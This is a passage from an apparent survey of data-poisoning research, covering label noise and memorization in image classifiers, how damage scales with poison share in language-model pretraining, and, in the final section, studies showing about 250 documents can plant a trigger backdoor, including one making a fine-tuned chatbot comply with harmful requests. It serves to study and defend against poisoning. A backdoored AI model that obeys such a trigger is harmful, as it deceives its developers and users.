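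The nearest-neighbour rule memorizes bad points, but it then errs on every input whose closest training example is one of them. If 10% of the training labels are random mistakes scattered among the clean examples, it gets about 10% of new inputs wrong. To memorize poison with almost no loss of accuracy on new inputs, a network would therefore have to confine each mistake to a region much smaller than the typical gap between examples.

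### How much can a network memorize?

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one. An image network with 1.65 million weights still fitted 100% of the training labels, though its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels. They also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ features. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, roughly a hundredth of the number in ResNet-18.

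Classical learning theory attributes good test results to the limited range of functions a model can represent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that this can't explain the good results of networks, because the same network that does well on real labels can also fit random ones.

A network that fits all its training data classifies every clean training image correctly, unless a poisoned copy of that image carries a different label. Poisoning can then cause errors only on new inputs. When Zhang and colleagues randomized some of the training labels, the networks still fitted every label, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

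### Random mistakes cancel out

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adding random labels also reduced the number of clean ones. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) separated the two effects in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* by keeping all the clean examples and adding randomly labelled ones. A random label is sometimes right by chance, so the table also gives the percentage of all labels that were correct and the percentage that each false label made up.

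| Dataset and network | Random labels per clean one | Correct label | Each false label | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4-layer convolutional network | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 101-layer ResNet | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% (right answer among the top five guesses) |

Averaging explains these results better than memorization does. In every row, the correct label is still the most common one for each kind of image. A network that learns how often each label accompanies a kind of image will rank the correct label first, even if that label leads by only one point. During training, the gradients from random labels point in many directions and mostly cancel, while those from clean labels add up. Larger batches, which average over more examples at each step, made the networks more tolerant of noise.

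Memorization was impossible in most of these runs because Rolnick and colleagues reused the clean images as poison. A single image could appear about a hundred times with conflicting labels, and no network can fit them all. In a smaller MNIST test, they mislabelled images from outside the clean set, which the network could have memorized, and accuracy was essentially the same.

The same objection applies to the MNIST test in which Lu and colleagues added a mislabelled digit for every clean one. The three-layer network lost only 0.1 points of accuracy there, about as little as the convolutional network. By their definition of the attack, the mislabelled digits were copies of training images, so at this ratio each image appeared once with its correct label and once with a false one. (They give the flipping rule only for their 3% tests, where digit $y$ became $10-y$. At 100%, that rule would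 have made one false label as common as the true one, so they probably spread the false labels over several classes.)

Priebe, Huang and colleagues proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) that, with enough data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the chance of a wrong label stays below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For ten classes the limit is 90%, the point at which the correct label stops being the most common. They also found this tolerance in networks with too few weights to fit every example, so tolerating random labels doesn't require spare capacity.

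Random forests show a similar pattern. A forest is a set of decision trees that each learn from a different random sample of the data and then vote. When Khan and Abusaqer mislabelled 20% of the MNIST images, logistic regression lost 7 points, a linear SVM lost 4.95, and a forest of 100 trees lost 0.75. Each tree can memorize the wrong labels in its sample, but the vote averages out the resulting errors, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations either.

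Random labels are a weak attack. Rolnick and colleagues also tested false labels biased towards particular classes, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one on MNIST. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common false label was nearly as frequent as the true one, and then it fell clearly. An attacker who controls enough of the labels could make a false label that common on purpose.

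One of their tests does fit the memorization hypothesis. A six-layer network lost only about half as much accuracy when the randomly labelled images came from CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other kinds of objects, as it did with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. It lost almost none when the images were pure pixel noise. A network can assign any label to images unlike those in the test set without affecting its test predictions, as the nearest-neighbour rule did with the bad point at 10.

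### When is fitting a mistake harmless?

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that good learners have to memorize. Natural datasets contain many rare kinds of example that appear only once or twice, such as a bus photographed from directly above. A learner that sees one such picture can't tell whether its label is correct. If it ignores all such examples, it fails on the rare kinds in the test set, so the most accurate strategy is to fit them all, including the mislabelled ones. Feldman's argument explains why a network would memorize poison, but not why doing so would be harmless.

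*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2020) shows that a linear model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. For this to happen, the data must vary strongly in a few directions, which carry the signal, and weakly in far more directions than there are training examples. Training must also choose the smallest weights that fit the data, as gradient descent does when a linear model's weights start at zero, and the label noise must be random.

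For example, suppose each input has one useful feature, which is +1 or −1 according to its class, and 10,000 minor features, each randomly +0.1 or −0.1. A linear model puts a weight of 1 on the useful feature, so it scores a positive example at +1. To fit a false "negative" label, it has to lower that score to −1. It can do this by subtracting 0.02 times the example's minor features from their weights. The squares of those features add up to 100, so this lowers the score by 2.

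The minor features of any other input have little in common with these, so the products mostly cancel and that input's score changes by only about 0.02. A hundred such mistakes shift a typical score by about 0.2, which changes almost no predictions. With 2,500 mistakes, the typical shift is about 1, and the model gets roughly a sixth of new inputs wrong.

A linear model can therefore absorb bad examples too, if it has many more features than bad examples. Logistic regression on MNIST has only 784 pixel features for tens of thousands of images, which is too few to do this. Networks seem to absorb bad examples only partly. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained until they fit noisy labels usually lose some accuracy, but not all of it.

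### Does more capacity bring more resistance?

Lu and colleagues found that logistic regression was usually the easiest of their three MNIST models to poison and the convolutional network the hardest. These models differ in more than capacity, since a convolutional network also applies the same small filters across the whole image, which suits photographs and digits, and has higher accuracy when trained on clean data. The order also depends on the attack, since Gradient Canceling did more damage to the convolutional network than to the three-layer network.

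Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, varied the width of networks (the number of units per layer) under fixed amounts of label noise. They trained two-layer networks on MNIST, and ResNet-34 and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Wider networks usually did as well or better when there was little noise, but when noise was high enough for the size of the dataset, test loss was lowest at a middle width and rose in wider networks.

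The rise can begin at 20% noise when the training set is small. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset with ordinary weight decay, it appeared at 30% noise when the false labels depended on the true class, but was still absent at 40% when they were uniformly random. The more structured mistakes therefore did more harm to very wide networks.

Xue and colleagues attribute the effect to how much the trained model varies from one noisy dataset to the next. In a simplified linear network, the variation caused by label noise grows with width and with the ratio of noise to training examples, so more clean data should delay the rise. Consistent with this, with 60% noise on MNIST, the rise appeared when they used a twentieth of the data but not when they used half.

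Stronger weight decay did not remove the rise in loss. It lowered the loss most for networks of medium width, which made the disadvantage of the widest ones clearer. Xue and colleagues also removed randomly chosen weights before training, a crude form of compression. On CIFAR-10, the full network had the lowest loss with 20% noise, but a sparser one did with 40%. All this evidence comes from random and class-dependent label mistakes, not optimized poison. The loss can also rise when a network makes no more errors but becomes more confident in them.

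Hoang (2024) challenges this idea more directly in *The poison of dimensionality*, which studies linear and logistic regression with a defence that limits the influence of any single example during training. Hoang proved that if the number of parameters is at least $169H^2/P^2$, where $H$ is the number of honest examples and $P$ the number of poisoned ones, an attacker can make any chosen weights a point where training stops. With 1% poison, this threshold is about 1.7 million parameters.

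In high dimensions, the gradient of an honest example is almost perpendicular to the direction the model should move in, so each honest example contributes very little. A poisoned example's gradient can point exactly where the attacker wants. Hoang estimates that this makes a poisoned example $\sqrt{D}$ times more effective than an honest one, where $D$ is the number of parameters, and that the advantage disappears if the attacker can only flip labels. That would help explain why large models look so safe in experiments with flipped labels.

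The proof applies only when honest data vary equally in all directions, the opposite of the condition for harmless overfitting, and when there are at least $6272\,D\ln D$ honest examples, about 150 billion for 1.7 million parameters. In Hoang's experiments, damage appeared at much smaller scales. On MNIST, with one poisoned gradient in each batch of 1,000, a classifier built on random features got better and then much worse as the number of features grew. However, the attacker injected gradients directly instead of images, and Hoang's argument about neural networks is informal.

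Very wide networks can also be fragile when labels are scarce. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) calculated the worst possible label flips for extremely wide networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a social network. On a small graph of a karate club's members, one well-chosen flip cut accuracy by 50%. Replacing the network's ReLU units with a linear function made it considerably more robust, the opposite of what the memorization hypothesis would suggest. However, the ranking of architectures changed from one dataset to another, and results from a graph with a few labelled members may not carry over to a dataset of 50,000 photographs.

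### The same capacity helps an attacker with a narrow goal

In the example with 10,000 minor features, an attacker who wants a single error can add a copy of the target input with the wrong label. The model fits the copy through its minor features, which the target shares, so the target's score falls from +1 to −1. Other inputs' scores change by about 0.02. Lowering overall accuracy is much harder, because ordinary inputs share only the useful feature, and thousands of clean examples keep its weight from changing much.

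Attacks on real networks show a similar contrast between targeted and indiscriminate poisoning. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* reports 900 targeted gradient-matching attacks on CIFAR-10 test images of planes, with 1% of the training data poisoned and plausible labels on the poisoned images. The attacks succeeded 78.94% of the time on average. When the same technique was aimed at overall accuracy, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only about 6 points at a 3% poisoning ratio.

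Success also varied widely by target. Every trial succeeded in 58.67% of the attacks, while fewer than two in five trials succeeded in 17.44%. Success averaged 93.83% on images that clean networks had classified inconsistently during training. On images they had learned reliably, the average was as low as 47.28% for some target classes. On Feldman's account, this may be because a network has few similar examples to rely on when it classifies an unusual image, so a handful of poisoned ones can determine its prediction.

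Backdoors rely on the same ability to learn a narrow rule, but they need little spare capacity. Khan and Abusaqer's linear models learned their white-square trigger almost as well as the random forest. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) reports that stronger regularization weakened backdoors in image networks but always lowered test performance. Training for 450 passes instead of 90 raised training accuracy and made the backdoor more effective. A developer who limits memorization to keep poison out may therefore also keep the network from learning some of the rare examples Feldman argues it needs.

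### How could an experiment isolate memorization?

Memorization can plausibly explain why bad examples do little harm when they lie far from ordinary inputs, or when a network can fit them through features few other inputs share. Averaging better explains resistance to random labels. Neither accounts well for resistance to TGDA or Gradient Canceling. Those attacks keep the images' original labels, so a network can learn from the poisoned images without memorizing them as exceptions.

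A better-controlled test would train one architecture, such as ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 at several widths with the same 3% poison ratio, using no copies of the clean images. It would use three kinds of poison: random labels, one fixed false label for each class, and optimized valid images like those from the metagradient attack. The attacker would have to recompute the optimized images for every width, because poison made for one network often works less well on another. After each pass through the training data, the researchers would record accuracy on the poisoned, clean and test images separately.

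Researchers could test this by training networks of different widths on poisoned data, then repeating each run with the poison removed just before the network starts to fit it. If the two runs reach the same test accuracy, memorizing the poison did not reduce it. If memorization protects large networks, the damage should also shrink at the widths where the network first has room to fit every poisoned example. If narrow networks that never fit the poison lose no more accuracy than wide ones, memorization isn't what protects the wide networks.

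The optimized images would still leave doubt about whether a better attack exists. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) removes that doubt for flipped labels in infinitely wide networks. Its method calculates the smallest number of flips that changes a given prediction, on datasets as large as CIFAR-10. Sabanayagam and colleagues' earlier method could handle only a few hundred labelled examples. Comparing this minimum with the number of random flips that does the same damage would show how much of the apparent resistance comes from random flipping being a weak attack. The method could compare networks of different depths, but not of different widths, and it doesn't cover poisoned images.

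## How does the damage change as the training set grows?

Most of the experiments described so far trained on fewer than 100,000 images, while language models train on far more data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) puts one heavily filtered web dataset at about 3.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Whether poisoning gets harder at that scale depends partly on whether the amount of poison grows along with the clean data.

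### A fixed fraction and a fixed count

In Lu and colleagues' MNIST experiments, a 3% ratio meant 1,260 poisoned images among 42,000 clean ones. The table shows what happens to that attacker as the developer collects more data.

| Clean examples | Ratio if the attacker still has 1,260 | Poison needed to keep the ratio at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 42,000 | 3% | 1,260 |
| 420,000 | 0.3% | 12,600 |
| 4.2 million | 0.03% | 126,000 |
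| 42 million | 0.003% | 1.26 million |

If an attacker can add only a fixed number of poisoned examples, each new clean example lowers the poisoned fraction, and the remaining damage depends on how steeply damage falls with that fraction. If the attacker controls a fixed fraction instead, the damage depends on whether poisoning 3% of a large set does as much harm as poisoning 3% of a small one. Backdoors are an exception, since a few hundred poisoned documents can plant one in training sets of very different sizes.

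### Why early successes did not carry over

Lu and colleagues ran PoisonSVM and the back-gradient attack on MNIST's 1s and 7s, about 13,000 training images. They varied the number of clean images while keeping the poisoning ratio at 3%, and both attacks weakened as the training set grew.

PoisonSVM was originally tested with at most nine poisoned images alongside 100 clean ones, and back-gradient with at most 60 alongside 1,000. These tests were too small to show how slow it is to optimize poisoned images one at a time. On the full dataset, back-gradient barely harmed the convolutional network.

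One likely reason is that a small clean set leaves much of the model undetermined. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 100 images can't determine all the weights of even a linear model. A few poisoned images can then move the weights in directions that don't change the model's outputs on the clean images. Thousands of clean images leave few such directions, so a poisoned image has to outweigh the effect of many clean ones to move the weights.

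The experiment covers two attacks, neither strong by later standards, so it can't establish that every attack does less damage as the training set grows while the poisoning ratio stays fixed. Gradient Canceling seriously damaged logistic regression on the full MNIST set at the same 3% ratio, so a few tens of thousands of clean examples don't protect a model by themselves.

### Measuring general damage in language models

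Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how a language model's general quality falls as the poison increases. They started from scratch with pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of general text. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean one with the same architecture, number of training tokens and optimization schedule.

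| Parameters | Layers | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 8 | 8.7 billion |
| 388 million | 12 | 12.8 billion |
| 490 million | 16 | 13.9 billion |
| 774 million | 16 | 16.5 billion |
| 1,287 million | 12 | 39.9 billion |

The clean text came from C4, a public collection of web pages. Each poisoned sequence was a short chat in which the user's message contained one unusual character repeated ten times. The assistant's reply was either gibberish generated from random bytes or a French translation of the opening of an English document. These chats were inserted between clean documents until poison made up a chosen share of all tokens, so the poison rate is a share (λ), not a ratio.

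Their measure of damage is based on perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They computed the relative increase on clean held-out text,

$$\Delta(\lambda) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\lambda)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \;\approx\; C\,\lambda^{a}$$

so a rise from 20 to 21 gives Δ = 5%. The approximation on the right is the power law that fitted their results. On a plot with logarithmic axes it is a straight line, whose slope is the exponent $a$ and whose height depends on $C$.

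At the training lengths used in the comparison, both the slope and the intercept rose with model size. A larger model can therefore suffer more damage than a smaller one when the poison share is high but less when it is low, because a steeper slope makes the damage shrink faster as the share falls. For example, suppose a small model has $C = 1$ and $a = 0.8$, and a large one has $C = 3$ and $a = 1.2$. With 10% poison, perplexity rises by 16% for the small model and 19% for the large one. With 1% poison, it rises by 2.5% and 1.2%, respectively.

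The exponent also changed during training. It started near 1, then rose above 1 in the larger models and fell towards 0 in the smaller ones. When the exponent is near 0, the amount of poison hardly matters.

The larger models also trained on more tokens, so part of the apparent effect of size could come from longer training. The largest trained on 39.9 billion tokens, about twice the 19.9 billion given by Halder and colleagues' own formula for the training budget. The poisoned chats also all contain the same odd character. A model can learn to predict nonsense only after that character, which limits the harm to ordinary text.

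### Why the damage should grow with the square of the poison

Halder and colleagues proved that in a well-behaved training problem the exponent should be 2. Let $w_0$ be the weights that minimize the clean loss, $H$ the curvature of that loss at $w_0$, and $g_p$ the average gradient of the loss on the poison at $w_0$. Their argument has four steps.

1. The developer minimizes $(1-\lambda)$ times the clean loss plus λ times the poison loss. At $w_0$ the clean gradient is zero, so the only gradient left is $\lambda g_p$.
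2. The weights move until the clean loss pushes back equally hard. A small move $\Delta w$ produces a clean gradient of $H\,\Delta w$, so the weights settle at $\Delta w \approx -\lambda H^{-1} g_p$. Half the poison moves them half as far.
3. The loss on held-out clean data is also at its lowest point at $w_0$. Near the bottom of a valley the ground is almost flat, and the height grows with the square of the distance from the lowest point.
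4. Half the poison therefore moves the weights half as far and does a quarter of the damage.

With $G$ for the curvature of the held-out loss, the damage is approximately

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\; g_p^{\top} H^{-1} G\, H^{-1} g_p$$

For example, a model with one weight might have a clean loss of $\frac12(w-2)^2$ and a poison loss of $\frac12(w-5)^2$. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the data is poisoned, the mixture has its minimum at $w = 2 + 3\lambda$, where the clean loss is $4.5\lambda^2$. Reducing the poison from 2% to 1% moves the minimum from 2.06 to 2.03 and cuts the clean loss to a quarter, from 0.0018 to 0.00045.

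The inverse Hessian that caused problems for older attacks appears here too, and the proof needs the same assumptions about the optimum. It also assumes the poison stays the same as its share shrinks. An attacker can deliberately violate this assumption. Gradient Canceling does so by moving its poison further from the clean data to compensate for having less of it.

### What could make the exponent smaller

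Stopping training before the optimum can explain an exponent near 1. The held-out loss still has a slope at that point, so a small shift in the weights changes the loss in proportion to the shift, not its square. A poisoned run also contains fewer clean tokens than a clean run of the same length, and the resulting increase in loss is proportional to the share of the run taken up by poison.

Halder and colleagues accept that early stopping gives a linear term. They argue that the fractional exponents of the larger models need another explanation, because a smooth loss yields only whole powers of λ. They propose heavy-tailed data, in which rare, very large values account for a sizeable part of the average, as a few billionaires do for average wealth.

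Heavy tails matter when the learner limits each example's influence to some level τ. A low limit discards clean information from rare, extreme examples, while a high limit gives each poisoned example more influence. Suppose the error from discarded information is $1/\tau$ and the error from poison is $\lambda\tau$. The damage is then $(1/\tau + \lambda\tau)^2$.

With 1% poison, the best limit is 10. The two errors are then 0.1 each, so the damage is (0.1 + 0.1)² = 0.04. With 0.01% poison, the best limit is 100, the errors are 0.01 each, and the damage is 0.0004. Reducing the poison by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by the same factor, so the damage is proportional to the poison fraction instead of its square.

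In general, if the discarded information falls as $\tau^{-\beta}$ and the influence of the poison grows as $\tau^{\gamma}$, the exponent is

$$a = \frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma}$$

When the tails are light, the information lost above a high limit vanishes faster than any power of τ, so β in the formula grows without bound and the exponent returns to 2. The exponent differs from 2 only if the data has heavy tails and the limit rises as the poison share falls.

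They also solved a simplified regression model in which each example carries information about a single parameter. In this model, the damage exponent depends on the number of examples per parameter. When each parameter has many clean examples, they dilute the poison. When each has only a few, a single poisoned example can completely determine one parameter, but it affects no others. For a moderately heavy tail (a tail exponent of 2), the damage exponent is 1 with many examples per parameter and 0.5 with few, and simulations agreed with both values.

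This is a theoretical reason to expect the same small fraction of poison to do less harm as the dataset grows relative to the model. It fits the MNIST result, where the attacks were strongest on the smallest training sets, though Halder and colleagues do not discuss that experiment. The order of the two regimes reverses for extremely heavy tails (a tail exponent below about 1.24).

To apply the theory to language models, Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts as the limit τ, because training fits high-curvature directions quickly and leaves nearly flat ones unfinished. They estimated how many directions were nearly flat in a 168-million-parameter model trained on 3 billion tokens. The share with curvature below a given value fell only as about the 0.33 power of that value, so lowering the cutoff 1,000-fold still left about a tenth as many directions. They call this account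 of language models a plausible mechanism, and several of its assumptions remain untested.

An exponent between 1 and 2 is weak evidence for heavy tails, because the sum of a linear and a quadratic term can look like a fractional power over a limited range. For example, if the damage at a share $\lambda$ were $\lambda + 100\lambda^2$, it would rise 18-fold, from 0.11% at a share of 0.1% to 2% at a share of 1%. A single power law with an exponent of 1.26 would give the same rise.

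The exponent's fall towards 0 in the smaller models is harder to explain. The theory gives an exponent of 0 only if the training time lengthens as the poison share falls, but the experiments compared runs at nearly the same token count. At a fixed training time, the same formula gives an exponent between 1 and 2.

### What the exponents imply for small amounts of poison

Suppose that poisoning 1% of the training set raises perplexity by 10%. If the amount of poison stays fixed while the clean data grows a hundredfold, the poisoned share falls to about 0.01%. The table shows the increase in perplexity at that share.

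| Exponent | Increase at 1% poison | Increase at 0.01% poison | Effect of halving the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.001% | Damage falls to a quarter |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | Damage falls to a half |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | Damage falls to 71% |

The three predictions differ a thousandfold at 0.01% even though they agree at 1%. Extrapolating from an exponent fitted at high poison shares to much lower shares can therefore give badly wrong predictions. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than backdoor studies do, and they expect their law to change at very small shares, where some parameters have too few clean examples to dilute the poison.

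### Corrupted text at a fixed fraction

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a term for the quality of the data,

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}\,Q^{\gamma}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, $Q$ the fraction of samples left intact, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. (These β and γ are unrelated to the exponents of the previous formula.)

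They trained an eight-layer language model on 0.1, 1 and 10 billion tokens of C4. They corrupted between 0 and 50% of the samples by replacing half of the tokens in each with random ones. Their fit gives β ≈ 0.396 and γ ≈ 0.401. With these values, we can use the formula to calculate what happens when the dataset grows and the corrupted fraction stays at one half.

| Training tokens | Added loss with half the samples corrupted | Increase in perplexity |
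|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 0.31 | 37% |
| 1 billion | 0.13 | 13% |
| 10 billion | 0.05 | 5% |

When a fixed fraction of the training set is randomly corrupted, the damage shrinks about 2.5-fold with each tenfold increase in data. The corruption acts like a reduction in the amount of data, which matters less to a model of fixed size when data is plentiful.

In the formula from Subramanyam and colleagues, the exponents γ (on data quality $Q$) and β (on dataset size $D$) are almost equal for language modelling, so halving $Q$ has nearly the same effect as halving $D$. This suggests that corrupting a sample does about as much harm as removing it, and that the effective amount of data shrinks about as fast as its quality. Subramanyam and colleagues instead read γ < 1 as a sign that it shrinks more slowly. In translation from English to German, where they blanked out half the tokens of each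 corrupted pair, γ was about 0.17 and β about 0.25. Corrupting half the pairs was like losing 38% of them, so the model still learned something from the damaged pairs.

The law also implies that when a small share of the samples is corrupted, the damage is proportional to that share. With 10 billion tokens, corrupting 1% of the samples would add only about 0.0006 to the loss.

### Junk added to a fixed pool of clean text

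In those runs, corruption destroyed clean text. Mohri and colleagues instead kept 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and added junk to them. The junk was either strings built from 10,000 made-up words or further web pages with their words in random order, the latter amounting to up to eight times as much text as the original pool. They tested a wide range of model sizes and training lengths, with many passes over the data.

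Every amount of junk hurt a model with 15 million parameters, but the harm shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, models trained with shuffled pages eventually beat the one trained on the clean pool alone. The exception was the mixture with eight times as much shuffled text, which was still improving when training ended at 100 billion tokens. Shuffled pages keep some information, because related words, such as "France" and "Paris", still appear in the same document. Random strings hold no such information, and larger models trained with them came close to matching the model trained on the clean pool alone.

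The experiment favours junk text in one respect, because a model that has trained on the same 670 million tokens many times has little left to learn from them, and even poor new text can help. The benefit also requires much more computation. A developer with a fixed computing budget would still do worse by using most of it on junk.

*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports a similar pattern on OpenWebText, a collection of about 8 million documents. As the experimenters added incorrect data to the clean text, they increased the batch size and the number of steps so that each model saw the same amount of clean text. The loss on clean test text rose only slightly. However, when the added data came to 50% or 100% of the clean data, training failed to converge at the usual batch size and needed larger batches.

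### When noise makes training fail

Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) found a more severe outcome in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*. They inserted random tokens into the clean documents used to train models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, and counted how often the loss rose sharply and stayed high. They ran each setting with 20 random seeds, and none of the matching runs on clean text diverged in this way.

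Noise drawn from five tokens made training fail far more often than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary of 200,000, and it made almost no difference whether those five tokens were common or rare. Inserting noise between clean tokens did more damage than overwriting them. An earlier study found only modest increases in loss and no failures, but it drew its noise from the whole vocabulary.

Larger models failed more often at the same noise share, and depth mattered much more than width. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters failed in 15% of runs when noise made up only 5% of the tokens. So more parameters don't always bring more tolerance, although Mohri and colleagues' results might suggest they do. Mohri and colleagues put junk in separate documents, whereas in this experiment the noise interrupted real sentences.

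These models also lacked a common stabilizer that rescales the inputs to the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. The failures therefore show that noise can destabilize a training run, but not how often it would do so in a run with more safeguards.

### How random corruption differs from optimized poison

None of these language-model experiments used text optimized to cause damage. Random tokens, like random labels in image classifiers, produce gradients that largely cancel. Random tokens also look unlike ordinary text, so a large model can learn to treat them separately. The remaining damage is mostly lost capacity and training time, with occasional instability.

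An attacker who optimizes the poison can instead aim its gradients along directions of low curvature, where the clean loss rises slowly and the $H^{-1} g_p$ in the quadratic formula is largest. If this moved the weights ten times as far as random junk does, the damage would be a hundred times greater at the same share of poison. If the poison itself stayed the same as its share changed, the damage would still scale with the square of the share, but with a much larger constant.

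Damage can fade more slowly as the poison share shrinks if the attacker optimizes the poison afresh for each amount. TGDA's damage to ResNet-18 rises roughly threefold between ratios of 3% and 100%, so it grows as about the 0.4 power of the poison share. That exponent comes from accuracy drops in an image classifier, not perplexities, and the curve can't be extended to 0.01%. Still, it means that results with random junk are a poor guide to how fast the damage from optimized poison fades.

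Mohri and colleagues think data could be harmful if it is false but looks just like good text, though they found little such data in Common Crawl. A model can't easily separate this text from the rest, and every false statement competes directly with true ones about the same subject.

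## Why can a fixed number of documents plant a backdoor in a language model?

Unlike general damage, a backdoor does not necessarily weaken as the developer adds clean text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the same backdoor in every model they tested, with training sets ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

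### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, following a common rule for matching data to model size. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. With three random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

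Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

To test for the backdoor, they gave each model the openings of 300 unseen documents, once unchanged and once with the trigger added at the end, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity here measures how unpredictable the model's own output is, not how well the model predicts genuine text. Sensible prose scores low and random tokens score very high. Text was already visibly degraded when perplexity rose by 50.

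With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size and every amount of clean text, but with 100 the attack failed. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, most consistently when there were 500 in total.

The experiment doesn't determine the exact minimum number of documents needed. That minimum could rise from, say, 120 for the smallest model to 240 for the largest without changing any of these outcomes. The increase would still be tiny compared with the growth in clean text.

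### A misleading name

Souly and colleagues call this a denial-of-service attack, a name they took from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024). In computer security, the term usually means an attack that makes a service unusable for everybody, but this one makes the model useless only when the trigger is present. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a website could put the trigger on its own pages, so that a chatbot that looks them up can't write anything sensible about them.

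Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced gibberish as rarely as the clean ones. The attack is therefore a backdoor, not indiscriminate poisoning, but its name can be confusing. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, describe it as "meant to impair the model's overall functionality". The 250-document result is not evidence that an attacker could impair overall functionality with so little text.

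### From a percentage to a count

Earlier work on pre-training assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. After post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect. The exception was a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests.

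The gibberish attack still worked when poison made up only 0.001% of the training data. But every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant a million tokens, and the experiment couldn't show whether the attack depended on the share of poisoned tokens or their number. The difference matters for large models because they train on more data, so a fixed share means more poisoned tokens. The table uses the average length of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, 1,680 tokens.

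| Model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

Writing 250 documents is easy, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that getting that many into a training set could require planting text on 100,000 to 1 million web pages.

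In the main experiment, model size and clean data grew together, so two opposite effects might have cancelled out. More clean text might weaken the backdoor, while a larger model might learn it from fewer examples. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found some support for the second effect in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples each, up to 2% of them poisoned, and larger models generally picked up harmful behaviour faster. Gemma 2, a family of Google models, probably showed the opposite trend. The researchers call their evidence on backdoors inconclusive but suggestive.

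*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports a similar trend. With 100 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many triggered inputs as a 770-million-parameter one. However, when the same researchers used poison to lower performance on other tasks, the largest model (11 billion parameters) was the least affected, as Bowen and colleagues point out.

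### Changing the clean data alone

Souly and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping the model fixed. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published intermediate versions. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

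Three versions of Pythia had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text. When trained further on batches made up entirely of poison, all three learned the backdoor within about four batches, although the last had seen four times as much clean text as the first.

The widest test used fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. They summarized the success rate with a fitted formula,

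$$\text{success} = 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

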